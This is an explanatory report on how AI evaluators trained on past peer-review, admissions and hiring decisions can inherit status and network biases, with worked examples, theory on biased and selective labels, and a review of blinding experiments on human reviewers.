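# What AI evaluators learn from biased records of institutional decisions

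## What a record of past decisions can teach an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator is a model that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects work or people. Developers train some of these models on gatekeeping outcomes, which are institutions' recorded decisions, such as which papers a conference accepted, which proposals a foundation funded, or which applicants a university admitted or a company hired. These decisions depend partly on merit, but also on the applicant's reputation and connections, what the institution wanted that year, and luck. A model that reproduces them may have learned to recognise good work or to predict whom the institution tends to favour, and it can get the same score on the usual test either way.

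Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) built one such model in *PaperScorer*. They gathered about 25,000 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected, and removed identifying information about the authors. They trained a model on most of these papers to predict whether the conference had accepted or rejected each one, then tested it on papers they had held back. The best version agreed with the conference on 68% of them, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

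Training means adjusting a model to fit examples. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that can already read and write, and it needs far fewer examples than building a model from nothing. The 68% is held-out accuracy, the share of recorded decisions that a model predicts correctly in cases kept out of its training. Unlike a fine-tuned evaluator, a prompted one is a general model that gets written instructions and no decisions to learn from.

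### Why developers use past decisions

A computer can test a program or check a formal proof line by line. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, observe that AI has advanced fastest in the parts of science where such checks exist. There is no such check for an untested research idea, an admissions essay or a job applicant. Even for finished research, the usual measure, a score on a shared benchmark, is incomplete. Konan and colleagues note that many contributions have no benchmark and that researchers disagree about which benchmarks matter.

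Records of past decisions are plentiful and cheap to learn from. Gong and colleagues trained evaluators on the rank of the journals that published social-science articles. Training three models for each of eight disciplines cost about $80 in fees and took about 72 hours on a single data-centre chip. They suggest the method may also work for grants, hiring and promotion, wherever committees have sorted candidates for long enough to leave a record.

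A recorded outcome used in this way is a proxy label. It stands in for the intended quality, the property the evaluator is supposed to judge. Gong and colleagues explicitly treat journal rank as an institutional proxy, "not as ground-truth quality". Developers have some choice of proxy. *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether AI can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, uses ICLR reviewers' soundness scores and ignores the final acceptance decision. Because those reviewers had read whole papers, it adds opinions on 327 of the proposals from 12 researchers who saw only the proposals. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its labels from benchmark results instead of reviewers' judgments. This removes the committee's favouritism, but it works only for ideas that end up on a leaderboard.

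Another reason to fine-tune is that prompted models can be too lenient. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes giving six OpenAI models 137 anonymised papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, along with the conference's reviewer guidelines. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers and the other two accepted about two-thirds, whereas the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. These are older models, and not all models are lenient. The newer GPT-5.5 leaned heavily towards rejection when Konan and colleagues asked it for verdicts. In both cases, instructions alone did not give the model the institution's threshold for acceptance, which it can learn from a few thousand past decisions.

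### AI review at the end of 2026

AI systems are already very good at writing criticism. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that AAAI-26, a major AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under a dollar a paper. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors. Because people chose whether to answer, the figures may somewhat overstate or understate how well the system did.

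King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, set a harder test in October. They compared Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of 124 papers with 134 human reviews of the same papers. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays selected experts to comment on drafts before submission. A model from a different company assessed both sets, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing which reviews were which. The AI reviews won on every criterion and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

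Neither result concerns the decision to accept or reject a paper. The Harvard service tells its reviewers not to dwell on whether a paper suits a particular journal, and the AAAI system gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. In the written comments that Biswas and colleagues collected, the most frequent complaint was that the AI reviews misjudged novelty, significance and likely impact. Developers now hope AI can learn to judge these qualities from records of past decisions.

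AI is also involved more than official deployments suggest. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, that randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy of limited use. The policy made almost no difference to decisions, but 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban admitted to using a model anyway, which makes the comparison less clear. An evaluator trained on decisions from 2026 is therefore trained partly on the influence of other models.

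### What goes into one decision

Past decisions can reflect the quality of the work, as when a reviewer finds a gap in a proof and recommends rejection. But nobody can measure quality directly to check the reviewer's judgment, and reviewers agree only loosely with one another. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

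Status bias is treating work of equal quality differently because of its author's standing. It requires a status cue, which is anything in the input that reveals that standing, such as a name, a university, or even a habit of wording. Aczel and colleagues describe a computer-science conference that used both single-blind review, in which reviewers see authors' names and affiliations, and double-blind review, in which neither side sees the other's. The single-blind reviewers were more likely than the double-blind reviewers to recommend papers by famous authors and from top universities and companies. Double-blind review reduces the influence of status but doesn't eliminate it, since reviewers can often guess who wrote a paper.

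Network bias is a difference in treatment due to personal or professional ties between judge and judged. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, measured it in 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at the journal *PLOS ONE*. They counted the steps of co-authorship between each reviewer and a manuscript's authors, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. Each step closer was associated with a rating about 0.11 points higher on a four-point scale. Reviewers two steps away still gave higher ratings than those further off, though neither group had much to gain, so nepotism does not explain the pattern well. Teplitskiy and colleagues think that closely connected people tend to belong to the same school of thought and find each other's assumptions reasonable. They had no separate measure of quality, so they could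 not say whether the close reviewers were too generous or the distant ones too harsh. According to *Reputation shortcoming in academic publishing*, an editor's former co-authors, and authors from institutions where the editor used to work, published more in the journal after the editor's appointment than other authors did.

The school-of-thought explanation matters for AI because a school's methods and vocabulary remain visible in an anonymised manuscript, while a friendship leaves no trace. If one school supplies most of a journal's reviewers, a model could learn to prefer that school's papers without seeing the authors' names.

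A journal can reject a sound paper without bias because the paper doesn't fit its criteria. Reviewers for *PLOS ONE* judge only whether a study is scientifically valid, while those for most prestigious journals also consider novelty and significance. A careful replication of a known result could therefore deserve acceptance at *PLOS ONE* and rejection at a more selective journal. An evaluator trained on a single venue's decisions will also learn that venue's preferences.

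Past decisions also reflect chance. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sent a random tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

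Bias and random error in past decisions affect a trained model differently. *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?* adopts Arkes's definition of bias as any systematic effect on ratings that is unrelated to true quality, which excludes random error. Random error has no pattern to learn, and it largely cancels over many thousands of papers. But a model can learn a systematic preference as it would any other pattern, and more data only makes that easier.

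### Why agreement with the record cannot settle the matter

A figure like 68% could mean that the model has learned to judge quality, because quality drove most of the decisions, or that it has learned whom and what the institution favours. A small invented example shows why the figure alone is not enough to tell which.

Suppose a committee decides on 100 papers. It accepts thirty that are plainly strong and rejects thirty that are plainly weak. The other forty are borderline and equally good, and the committee accepts the twenty from well-known groups and rejects the twenty from obscure ones. Well-known groups also wrote twenty of the strong papers and ten of the weak ones. Three evaluators then predict the decisions. The first uses only quality and guesses at random on borderline papers. The second uses only the group's standing and predicts acceptance for every paper from a well-known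 group. The third uses both and has learned to favor well-known groups when papers are borderline.

| Papers | Correct predictions: quality only | Correct predictions: standing only | Correct predictions: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 strong | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 30 weak | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 40 borderline | 20 (on average) | 40 | 40 |
| Total of 100 | 80 | 80 | 100 |

The evaluator with a perfect eye for quality ties with the one that never looked at the work. The perfect score goes to the evaluator that judges quality well and has copied the favouritism too. This mixed case is the one to expect in practice, since training rewards whatever improves the fit to the record, and a test on held-out decisions from the same institution rewards it again. (The formal theory of biased labels asks what extra assumptions would let anyone separate the parts.)

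The example is also unrealistic because it labels the papers strong, weak or borderline before anyone predicts anything, and no real record has those labels. Without them, an outsider who notices that well-known groups do better cannot tell whether they wrote better papers or got better treatment.

Hiding the authors' names from the model removes the crudest form of the problem, but the work itself still contains cues to their status. Konan and colleagues found that models shown images of the pages, with figures and layout, predicted decisions better than models given only the text. Good figures may reflect careful thinking, but they may also reflect a laboratory with money, staff and long practice at getting papers into this conference. We can't tell from the gain in accuracy which of these the model is picking up.

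Authors' standing can also carry real information about a paper's quality. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* notes that well-known authors presumably became well known by doing good research. If good research alone explained their success, they would succeed just as often with their names removed, so hiding names is a natural test of the reviewers. In the invented example, leaving the borderline papers aside, two-thirds of the papers from well-known groups are strong, compared with one-third of the rest. An evaluator unsure about a paper would therefore make fewer mistakes by taking the group's reputation into account. But it would also treat two equally good papers differently because of who wrote them, which is status bias. Developers will sometimes have to trade off overall accuracy against equal treatment of equal work.

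### What builders of these tools ought to state

If accuracy cannot show what a signal means, somebody has to say what they take it to mean. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) asks everyone who builds AI review tools to do this. She mainly criticises automated checks for supposed signs of rigour, such as whether a result replicates or whether the researchers registered their analysis in advance. She accepts AI for what she calls integrity filtering, which catches plagiarism, fake citations and results that the authors' own code does not reproduce. She objects to epistemic filtering, which uses a detectable sign to decide which work counts as more valuable, when builders show only that a machine can detect the sign.

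Her minimum standard requires builders to name the signal, the specific property it is meant to reveal, and the decision that will follow from it. They should also state the assumption that links the signal to the property, the ways it could fail, how reviewers might misread it, and how authors will adapt. She thinks "scientific quality" is too broad a target because it combines several properties, and the same signal can be informative about one and useless for another. In her example, which uses data from psychology, knowing whether a study replicated or whether its result was statistically significant helped to identify studies with a high signal-to-noise ratio, but not studies that had got the direction of the effect right.

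Baumann and colleagues call for a halt to AI-generated reviews until tests show that authors cannot game them. Hullman replies that no reviewer relying on proxies will ever pass such tests, even with human oversight, and that it is more useful to ask which distortions a field is willing to accept. She concedes that writing assumptions down does not make them true, though it does give critics something definite to test.

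A past acceptance is also a proxy, and her template fits it well. For an evaluator like the one Konan and colleagues built, the signal is the predicted chance of acceptance. Suppose a conference used that signal to choose which papers deserve a careful human reading, and the property of interest was soundness. The linking assumption would have to be that, among equally sound papers, nothing else that swayed past committees is visible in the paper. That is hard to believe for most conferences, since committees also reward novelty, and well-funded groups produce better-looking papers.

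## Theory: what can be recovered from biased labels

### The decision as a formula

A simple formula shows what a record of decisions contains, and what a model trained on it can get back out. Suppose a committee accepts a paper if

quality + *b* × status + chance > threshold

Status is 1 for a paper from a high-status institution and 0 for any other. *b* is the extra credit a paper gets for coming from a high-status institution, and chance is everything that would have been different with other reviewers. A committee with *b* = 0 may be erratic, but it has no status bias. Developers want the evaluator to learn the first term, but the record contains only the result of the whole sum, accept or reject.

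In an invented example, half of 1,000 papers come from high-status institutions and half from low-status ones, and 40% of each half are good. A good paper has quality 0.5 and a weak one 0, *b* is 0.2, the threshold is 0.9, and the chance term is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A weak paper from a low-status institution needs a chance term above 0.9, so it gets in 10% of the time. The same paper from a high-status institution needs one above 0.7, so it gets in 30% of the time. By the same calculation, a good paper gets in 60% of the time from a low-status institution and 80% of the time from a high-status one.

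| | High status | Low status |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers | 80% accepted | 60% accepted |
| Weak papers | 30% accepted | 10% accepted |

Status raises the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points for good and weak papers alike. Suppose we train an evaluator on many such decisions and make the generous assumption that it can tell good papers from weak ones without error. What it learns about status then depends on what else is in its input.

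### Visible, guessable and hidden status

If the input includes the institution, the model learns the acceptance rates in the table. It predicts an 80% chance of acceptance for a good paper from a high-status institution and 60% for an equally good paper from a low-status one, because those predictions fit the record best.

If nothing in the input reveals the institution, the model can learn only the average acceptance rate for each level of quality, which is 70% for good papers and 20% for weak ones. Status still affected the decisions in the training data, but for this model its effect acts like random noise that averages out over many papers.

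In between, the institution is missing but the text contains a cue to it, perhaps a turn of phrase or a type of equipment. Say the cue matches the true status 90% of the time. Of the good papers with a high-status cue, 90% really are high-status and the committee accepts 80% of those; the other 10% are not, and it accepts 60% of them. The model therefore predicts 78%. For good papers with a low-status cue it predicts 62%. So 16 of the 20 points have come back. (The cue is sometimes wrong, so the average gap between papers that truly come from the two kinds of institution is a little smaller, 12.8 points.)

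*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) proves a general version of this for university admissions. The bias a model inherits from its labels equals the gap in the labels between groups, multiplied by how much the model's best guess about group membership shifts when the cues change. In the example, that is 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16. The proof assumes that the bias in the labels depends only on group membership.

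Because the two factors multiply, removing either one would be enough, but removing the cues is hard. Isley and colleagues took 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy and used language models to neutralise names, pronouns and other signs of gender. They then trained a model to guess each applicant's gender from the edited text. Given one man and one woman at random, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with above 99% for the original documents and 50% for guessing. These figures can't be applied to the prestige of a university, but a research paper also contains many cues to that prestige, including its datasets, its computing budget and the earlier work it builds on.

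In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) found the same interaction in seven datasets on subjects such as income, credit and medical images. Label bias combined with features that reveal group membership could do far more harm than having too few training examples from the disadvantaged group, a problem that gets more attention.

The three models in the example have the same held-out accuracy. With a cut-off at 50%, each predicts acceptance for every good paper and rejection for every weak one, and agrees with the committee on 760 of the 1,000 papers. The differences appear when places are scarce, as when a conference has room for only 200 papers and takes those with the highest scores.

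| Status in the model's input | Scores for good papers | Scores for weak papers | Accuracy at a 50% cut-off | High-status papers among 200 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 80% or 60% | 30% or 10% | 76% | 200 |
| Guessable from a cue | 78% or 62% | 28% or 12% | 76% | about 180 |
| Hidden | 70% | 20% | 76% | about 100 |

The first model ranks the 200 good papers from high-status institutions at the top, and they take every place. The second ranks the 200 good papers with a high-status cue at the top, and 180 of those do come from high-status institutions. The third gives all 400 good papers the same score, so the conference chooses among them by lot. All three fill the programme with good papers only, so an organiser who checked the quality of the accepted papers would find nothing wrong with any of them, even though the first list excludes every good paper from a low-status institution.

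With a 50% cut-off and no limit on acceptances, even the first model does no harm, because the 20-point difference never moves a paper across the cut-off. But this depends on the particular acceptance rates. If the committee had accepted only 45% of the good low-status papers, a model that received status would have rejected all of them. So a test of an evaluator has to use its scores the way people will, whether to rank papers, fill a quota or apply a fixed cut-off.

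### When status improves the work

Status can also improve quality. A rich laboratory buys better instruments, and a famous department attracts strong colleagues who catch mistakes early. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes this feedback in academic careers, where outstanding institutions invite people who seem outstanding, and the colleagues they meet there make them better. In the formula, status then raises the quality term as well as adding the extra credit *b*.

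This makes the record much harder to interpret. The committee in the example accepts 50% of high-status papers and 30% of low-status ones. A second committee with no status bias would have the same acceptance rates if it accepted 70% of good papers and 20% of weak ones from any institution, and if 60% of high-status papers in its field were good, compared with 20% of low-status ones. Someone who has only the decisions and the institutions cannot tell the biased committee from the fair one, however many years of data they collect.

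To separate the two, an analyst needs an assumption or a measurement from outside the records. One option is to assume that the groups submit equally good work, which is convenient but often false. Another is to measure quality independently of the committee. An evaluator that reads the papers already has a partial measure of quality. If it could judge quality perfectly, it would have no legitimate use for status, because the benefit of better instruments would already show in the data. Real models miss part of what makes a paper good. If status correlates with the missing part, a model will use status as a substitute, even if the committee was fair.

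Isley and colleagues found what looks like a case of this. They first trained a model on the admissions office's real scores, with no bias added. When they changed only the signs of gender in an application, the model scored the version presented as a woman's about 0.6 points higher on a scale from 4 to 20, with a wide margin of error. Yet the office's own scores showed no significant gender gap once the researchers accounted for several hundred specific qualifications that its staff care about. The researchers think that the numerical summary of each application left out some of those qualifications, and that the model used gender as a proxy for them. The model treated otherwise identical applications differently, but that alone does not prove that the admissions staff did.

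Bias can also hide in the weight given to a perfectly legitimate feature. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service. If women do more of it, and past committees marked women down, a model may learn that public service counts for little. Removing every trace of gender from the input would not repair that weight. The equivalent in peer review would be a committee that favours rich laboratories and so teaches a model to overrate large experiments. Here "hidden status averages out" fails, because the feature is itself a weak cue to status. (Developers can try to correct for label bias during training, and experiments with planted bias test how well that works.)

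### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

The committee in the worked example accepted 280 of the 400 good papers and rejected 480 of the 600 weak ones, so it sorted 76% of papers correctly. A model trained only on those decisions, with a cut-off at 50%, sorts all 1,000 correctly. The labels contained no better judgment than the committee's own, but the model improved on them by dropping the chance term.

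Psychologists knew of this effect long before language models. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. Each clinician saw a patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that clinician's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical model's ratings correlated 0.31 with the diagnoses, and the typical clinician's correlated 0.28. The difference is small, but 86% of the models predicted the diagnoses better than the clinician they were fitted to. The share was the same when Goldberg built the models on half of the patients and tested them on the other half.

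The mathematics behind the comparison shows where the gain comes from. Leaving aside patterns that a weighted sum cannot express,

accuracy of the model = *G* × *R*ₑ

accuracy of the judge = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ

*G* measures how closely the judge's weighting of the scores matches the best possible weighting. *R*ₑ is how well the best weighting predicts the truth, and *R*ₛ is how well the judge's own weighting predicts the judge's ratings. All three are correlations, so none can exceed 1. For the typical clinician, *G* was 0.68 and *R*ₑ was 0.46, and multiplying them gives the model's accuracy of 0.31. *R*ₛ was about 0.77, because clinicians get tired or distracted and do not apply their own weighting consistently. Multiplying by *R*ₛ lowers the judge's accuracy to 0.24. The clinicians did slightly better than this because they noticed patterns that the weighted sum could not capture.

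A consistent bias, such as a fixed bonus for famous institutions, affects *G* because it pulls the judge's weighting away from the best one. Since *G* appears in both lines, the model keeps the judge's full bias and loses only the inconsistency. Arguably, the model applies the bias more reliably than the judge, since a tired reviewer sometimes overlooks an institution's fame.

Averaging many judges has a similar effect. When Goldberg pooled the ratings of all 29 clinicians, their average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Pooling had already removed most of the random error, so the model had little left to remove. Goldberg also quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of them will weigh it wrongly too.

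The same logic applies to language models. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model trained to imitate many experts can act like a majority vote among them if it always gives its most probable answer. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small, old language model, on invented facts as written by 100 simulated experts, who each had only 20% of the facts right. The model got more than 80% right. The experts' errors were independent, so the wrong answers scattered and the right one came up most often. Abreu and colleagues add that real people tend to share misconceptions, which a majority vote does not remove.

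An evaluator trained on thousands of peer-review decisions could therefore honestly outperform the average reviewer and still carry the field's favouritism.

Dawes's study of graduate admissions, first published in 1971, is the early work closest to this report's subject. Faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 psychology students one to five years after admission. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and those ratings.

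| Method of prediction | Correlation with later faculty ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee | 0.19 |
| Model of the committee | 0.25 |
| Random weights, with the right sign (average) | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 |

The methods below the first row combined a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The model of the committee beat the committee, as in Goldberg's study, though the committee's figure rests on only 23 students because its rating scale changed from year to year. Equal weights on the three inputs did much better than the model of the committee, and random weights did too, on average. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at but combine it poorly. If so, the committee's useful knowledge was that higher grades and scores are better, and copying the rest of its policy added nothing.

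This weakens the case for learning from past decisions, at least where a few good measurements exist. The comparison with peer review is loose, because an untested research idea has no test score or grade average. One of the three inputs, the selectivity of the student's college, is also a status cue. It may have helped because selective colleges prepare students well, or because such colleges impressed the Oregon faculty, whose opinions were the measure of success. The correlations are consistent with either explanation.

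### When only accepted cases have outcomes

Dawes could follow only the students whom Oregon had admitted. How the rejected applicants would have done, nobody knows. This is the problem of selective labels: an earlier decision determines which cases ever get an outcome. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a company sees the work only of those it hired. (Some methods work around the gap, for instance by using cases where the decision was close to random.)

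*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a model trained on the people chosen by a biased selection can favor the group that the selection disfavored. Suppose a manager interviews applicants from famous and obscure universities whose CVs are otherwise identical. The interview reveals how productive each applicant will be on a scale from 0 to 100, and productivity is spread evenly over the scale in both groups. The manager hires applicants from famous universities if they score above 50, but requires the others to score above 70. The employees from famous universities then average 75, and those from obscure universities average 85.

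A model trained on the employees' records to predict productivity from the CV and the university will predict 75 for the next applicant if the university is famous and 85 if it is obscure. If the manager becomes more prejudiced and demands 90 from applicants from obscure universities, the model's prediction for them rises to 95. A higher bar for a group makes those hired from it look more productive, so the model predicts higher productivity for the group's future applicants. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

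The result requires that outcomes exist only for the people selected, that the decision-maker holds one group to a stricter standard, for whatever reason, and that the decision-maker acts on information missing from the data, in this case the interview. If the CV had contained everything the manager knew, the model could have compared candidates who looked the same to the manager, and the stricter standard would not have affected its predictions.

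They also assume that the outcome itself is unbiased, which is a strong assumption in research. Suppose a model predicts the citations of published papers. Authors from obscure places may have needed better papers to get published, which should raise the model's predictions for them. But if readers cite famous authors more for equal work, the label also contains a status bias that lowers the predictions for obscure authors, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

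What matters most is the label. Rambachan and Roth compare three training set-ups, shown here for hiring.

| What the model predicts | Cases in the training data | Effect of more bias against a group |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the job | Only people hired | The model favours the group more |
| The decision to hire | All applicants | The model favours the group less |
| Hired and performed well, with everyone else counted as a failure | All applicants | The model favours the group less |

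A model trained on acceptances and rejections, like the one Konan and colleagues built from ICLR papers, belongs in the second row. The manager's prejudice enters its labels directly, and no reversal occurs. Developers trying to do better can end up in the third row if they have real outcomes for the accepted cases but fill in zeros for the rejected ones, which brings the old decisions back into the label.

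Rambachan and Roth checked their results on records of police searches in New York from 2008 to 2013. The direction of bias is different for police, because a prejudiced officer searches Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion. More of those searches then turn up nothing, which makes the group look less risky in the data. The researchers deleted some of the searches to create datasets with different amounts of bias, and treated the officers' stated reasons as the information hidden from the model. As bias grew, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while a model that predicted whether an officer would search placed more of them there. These results confirm the mechanism with realistic data, but they do not show that reversal is common in practice, because Rambachan and Roth built the conditions for it into the simulation.

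Reversal also does not make a model fair. In the hiring example, the true average is 50 in both groups, so both predictions are far too high, and the second is further off than the first. The same effect would hurt a group that past committees deliberately helped, since its successful members were held to a lower standard. If group membership is hidden but the model can reconstruct it perfectly from other features, the reversal still occurs unchanged. If the model can reconstruct it only partly, Rambachan and Roth show that the gap between the groups can move in either direction.

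### Why equally accurate models can differ

The three models in the worked example had different inputs, which at least gives an auditor a place to start. Models with the same inputs, training data and accuracy can also differ. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently when the data change. Which one a developer gets depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set a model's starting state.

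One of their experiments used BERT, an early language model. They fine-tuned 100 copies to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, varying only the random numbers used in the two stages of training. All the copies were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. D'Amour and colleagues then tested them on sentences about people in various occupations, where the wording determines the answer whatever the pronoun's gender. They measured how closely each copy's preferences followed the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some copies followed the stereotype about twice as closely as others. This correlation was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a developer who picked the most accurate copy would have learned almost nothing about how much it stereotyped.

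A model that relies on such a feature has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data without being a reason for it. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In underspecification, a model without the shortcut would score just as well on the data. In a structural failure, the shortcut improves the score, so any well-trained model will tend to learn it. They cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks were excellent predictors because they recorded an earlier expert's opinion, but they would be missing when the model had to make the diagnosis itself.

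Status bias in an evaluator can arise in both ways. The three models tie at 76% only because accuracy at a cut-off is a crude measure. Training normally uses a finer measure that rewards well-judged probabilities, such as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection). On this measure, the model that receives status has an error of 0.170, the one with the cue 0.174, and the one with neither 0.180. Using status or the cue gives a small but consistent advantage, so training on thousands of decisions will tend to favour it. This part of the problem is structural, and retraining with different random numbers will not remove it.

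In real papers, polished figures, fashionable methods and confident prose tend to occur together. Many different weightings of these features would therefore predict past decisions about equally well, though some depend on standing much more than others. Since past decisions don't determine which weighting an evaluator learns, two copies of the same evaluator could treat an unusual paper from an unknown university quite differently.

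There is evidence of such variation in reward models, evaluators that developers train on people's choices between pairs of AI answers and then use to train other AI systems. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compared ten reward models trained from the same starting model on the same data. Their scores for the same answer varied substantially, and not only because some models gave higher scores overall. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites several lines of research in which reward models with high accuracy on held-out data did not reliably produce well-behaved systems. Neither paper measured status bias, but the training method is close to the one used for evaluators of papers.

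D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour that matters, with inputs designed to expose it. They also warn that the result applies to the particular model tested, not to the method used to train it. An evaluator retrained on next year's decisions, or on the same decisions with a new random seed, needs to be tested again.

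## Experiments on human reviewers: what changes when names are hidden

Nobody can work out *b*, the extra credit for standing, from a committee's decisions alone, but an experiment on the reviewers can measure it. The organisers show the authors' names to randomly chosen reviewers and hide them from the rest. The two groups then judge papers that are equally good on average, so a difference in their verdicts larger than chance would produce comes from the names.

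Hiding names can make reviewers stricter or more lenient toward everyone, and it can also narrow the gap between high-status and low-status authors. Only a narrower gap is evidence of status bias. If acceptance falls from 30% to 25% for famous and unknown authors alike, reviewers have become stricter but no fairer. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of 52 experiments on peer review, Boudreau separates these effects and finds that trials give conflicting results even on whether anonymity makes reviewers stricter overall.

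### One paper under different names

Peters and Ceci (1982) ran the most notorious test, which also has the weakest design. They took twelve prestigious papers already published in psychology journals, gave them invented authors and institutions (such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research"), and resubmitted each to the same journal. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports that editors or reviewers recognised three of the papers and that the journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method.

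Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any paper under its original names, so the obscure names may not have caused the rejections. Reviewers disagree so much that the papers might have been rejected on a second reading anyway. If each paper had an even chance of rejection, as accepted papers did in the NeurIPS experiment, at least eight of the nine would be rejected about 2% of the time. If the chance was 80%, because the journals rejected most submissions, this would happen 44% of the time. The study also started a long argument about the ethics of deceiving editors.

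In 2016, Okike and colleagues compared reviewers who saw authors' names with reviewers who did not. They invented a study of communication in the operating room, planted five subtle errors in it, and named two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. An orthopaedics journal sent it out for review. According to Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016), 62 reviewers saw the names and 57 did not. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% of those who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of the rest. Because there were so few reviewers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) is wide, from about 4 to 34 percentage points. On average,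 reviewers in both groups found fewer than one of the five errors.

However, no reviewer saw the paper under an unknown author's name, so part of the 19-point gap could come from reviewers being stricter with anonymous papers in general.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) added that third version. The study used a finance paper written by two researchers at the same institute: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 people to review it. In the cleanest part of the experiment, the invitation named nobody, and the manuscript then showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

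| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Rejections were 43 percentage points more common under Inoua's name than under Smith's, with a confidence interval from about 30 to 55. Compared with hiding the name, showing Smith's reduced rejections and showing Inoua's increased them.

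In practice Inoua might have lost less. Some invitations named the author, and the people who agreed to review a paper by Inoua were milder than those who accepted an anonymous invitation. When this self-selection was included, the difference between Inoua's name and no name was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained.

### Trials with real submissions

A single paper can't represent a year's submissions, and few authors have won a Nobel prize. Trials that use a venue's ordinary submissions test papers more like those in the records that developers train on.

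Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, ran an early experiment at the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal. Of 1,498 submissions, the journal hid the authors' names on every other one. By Boudreau's account, it accepted 10.6% of the anonymous papers and 14.1% of the others. If each group had about 750 papers, the confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 7 percentage points.

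Referees were stricter when names were hidden, mainly with papers by authors from departments ranked 6 to 50, from abroad and from outside universities. Anonymity made little difference to authors at the five top departments or the lowest-ranked institutions, though most of these subgroup estimates are imprecise. If referees had simply favoured authors of higher standing, the losses would have followed standing more closely. Referees may have recognised the famous authors anyway. They identified the author of an anonymous paper 46% of the time, and did particularly well when the author was famous.

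The largest trial at a journal ran at *Functional Ecology* from 2019 to 2022. Fox and colleagues randomly assigned 3,739 submissions to review with or without authors' names, and editors sent 1,432 of them to reviewers. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* reports that anonymous papers got lower ratings and fewer invitations to revise. Authors from richer countries, and from countries with better English, did much better than others when reviewers saw the names and about equally well when they didn't. *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* (Fox, 2023) describes this as a bonus for authors from rich countries, with no penalty for the rest.

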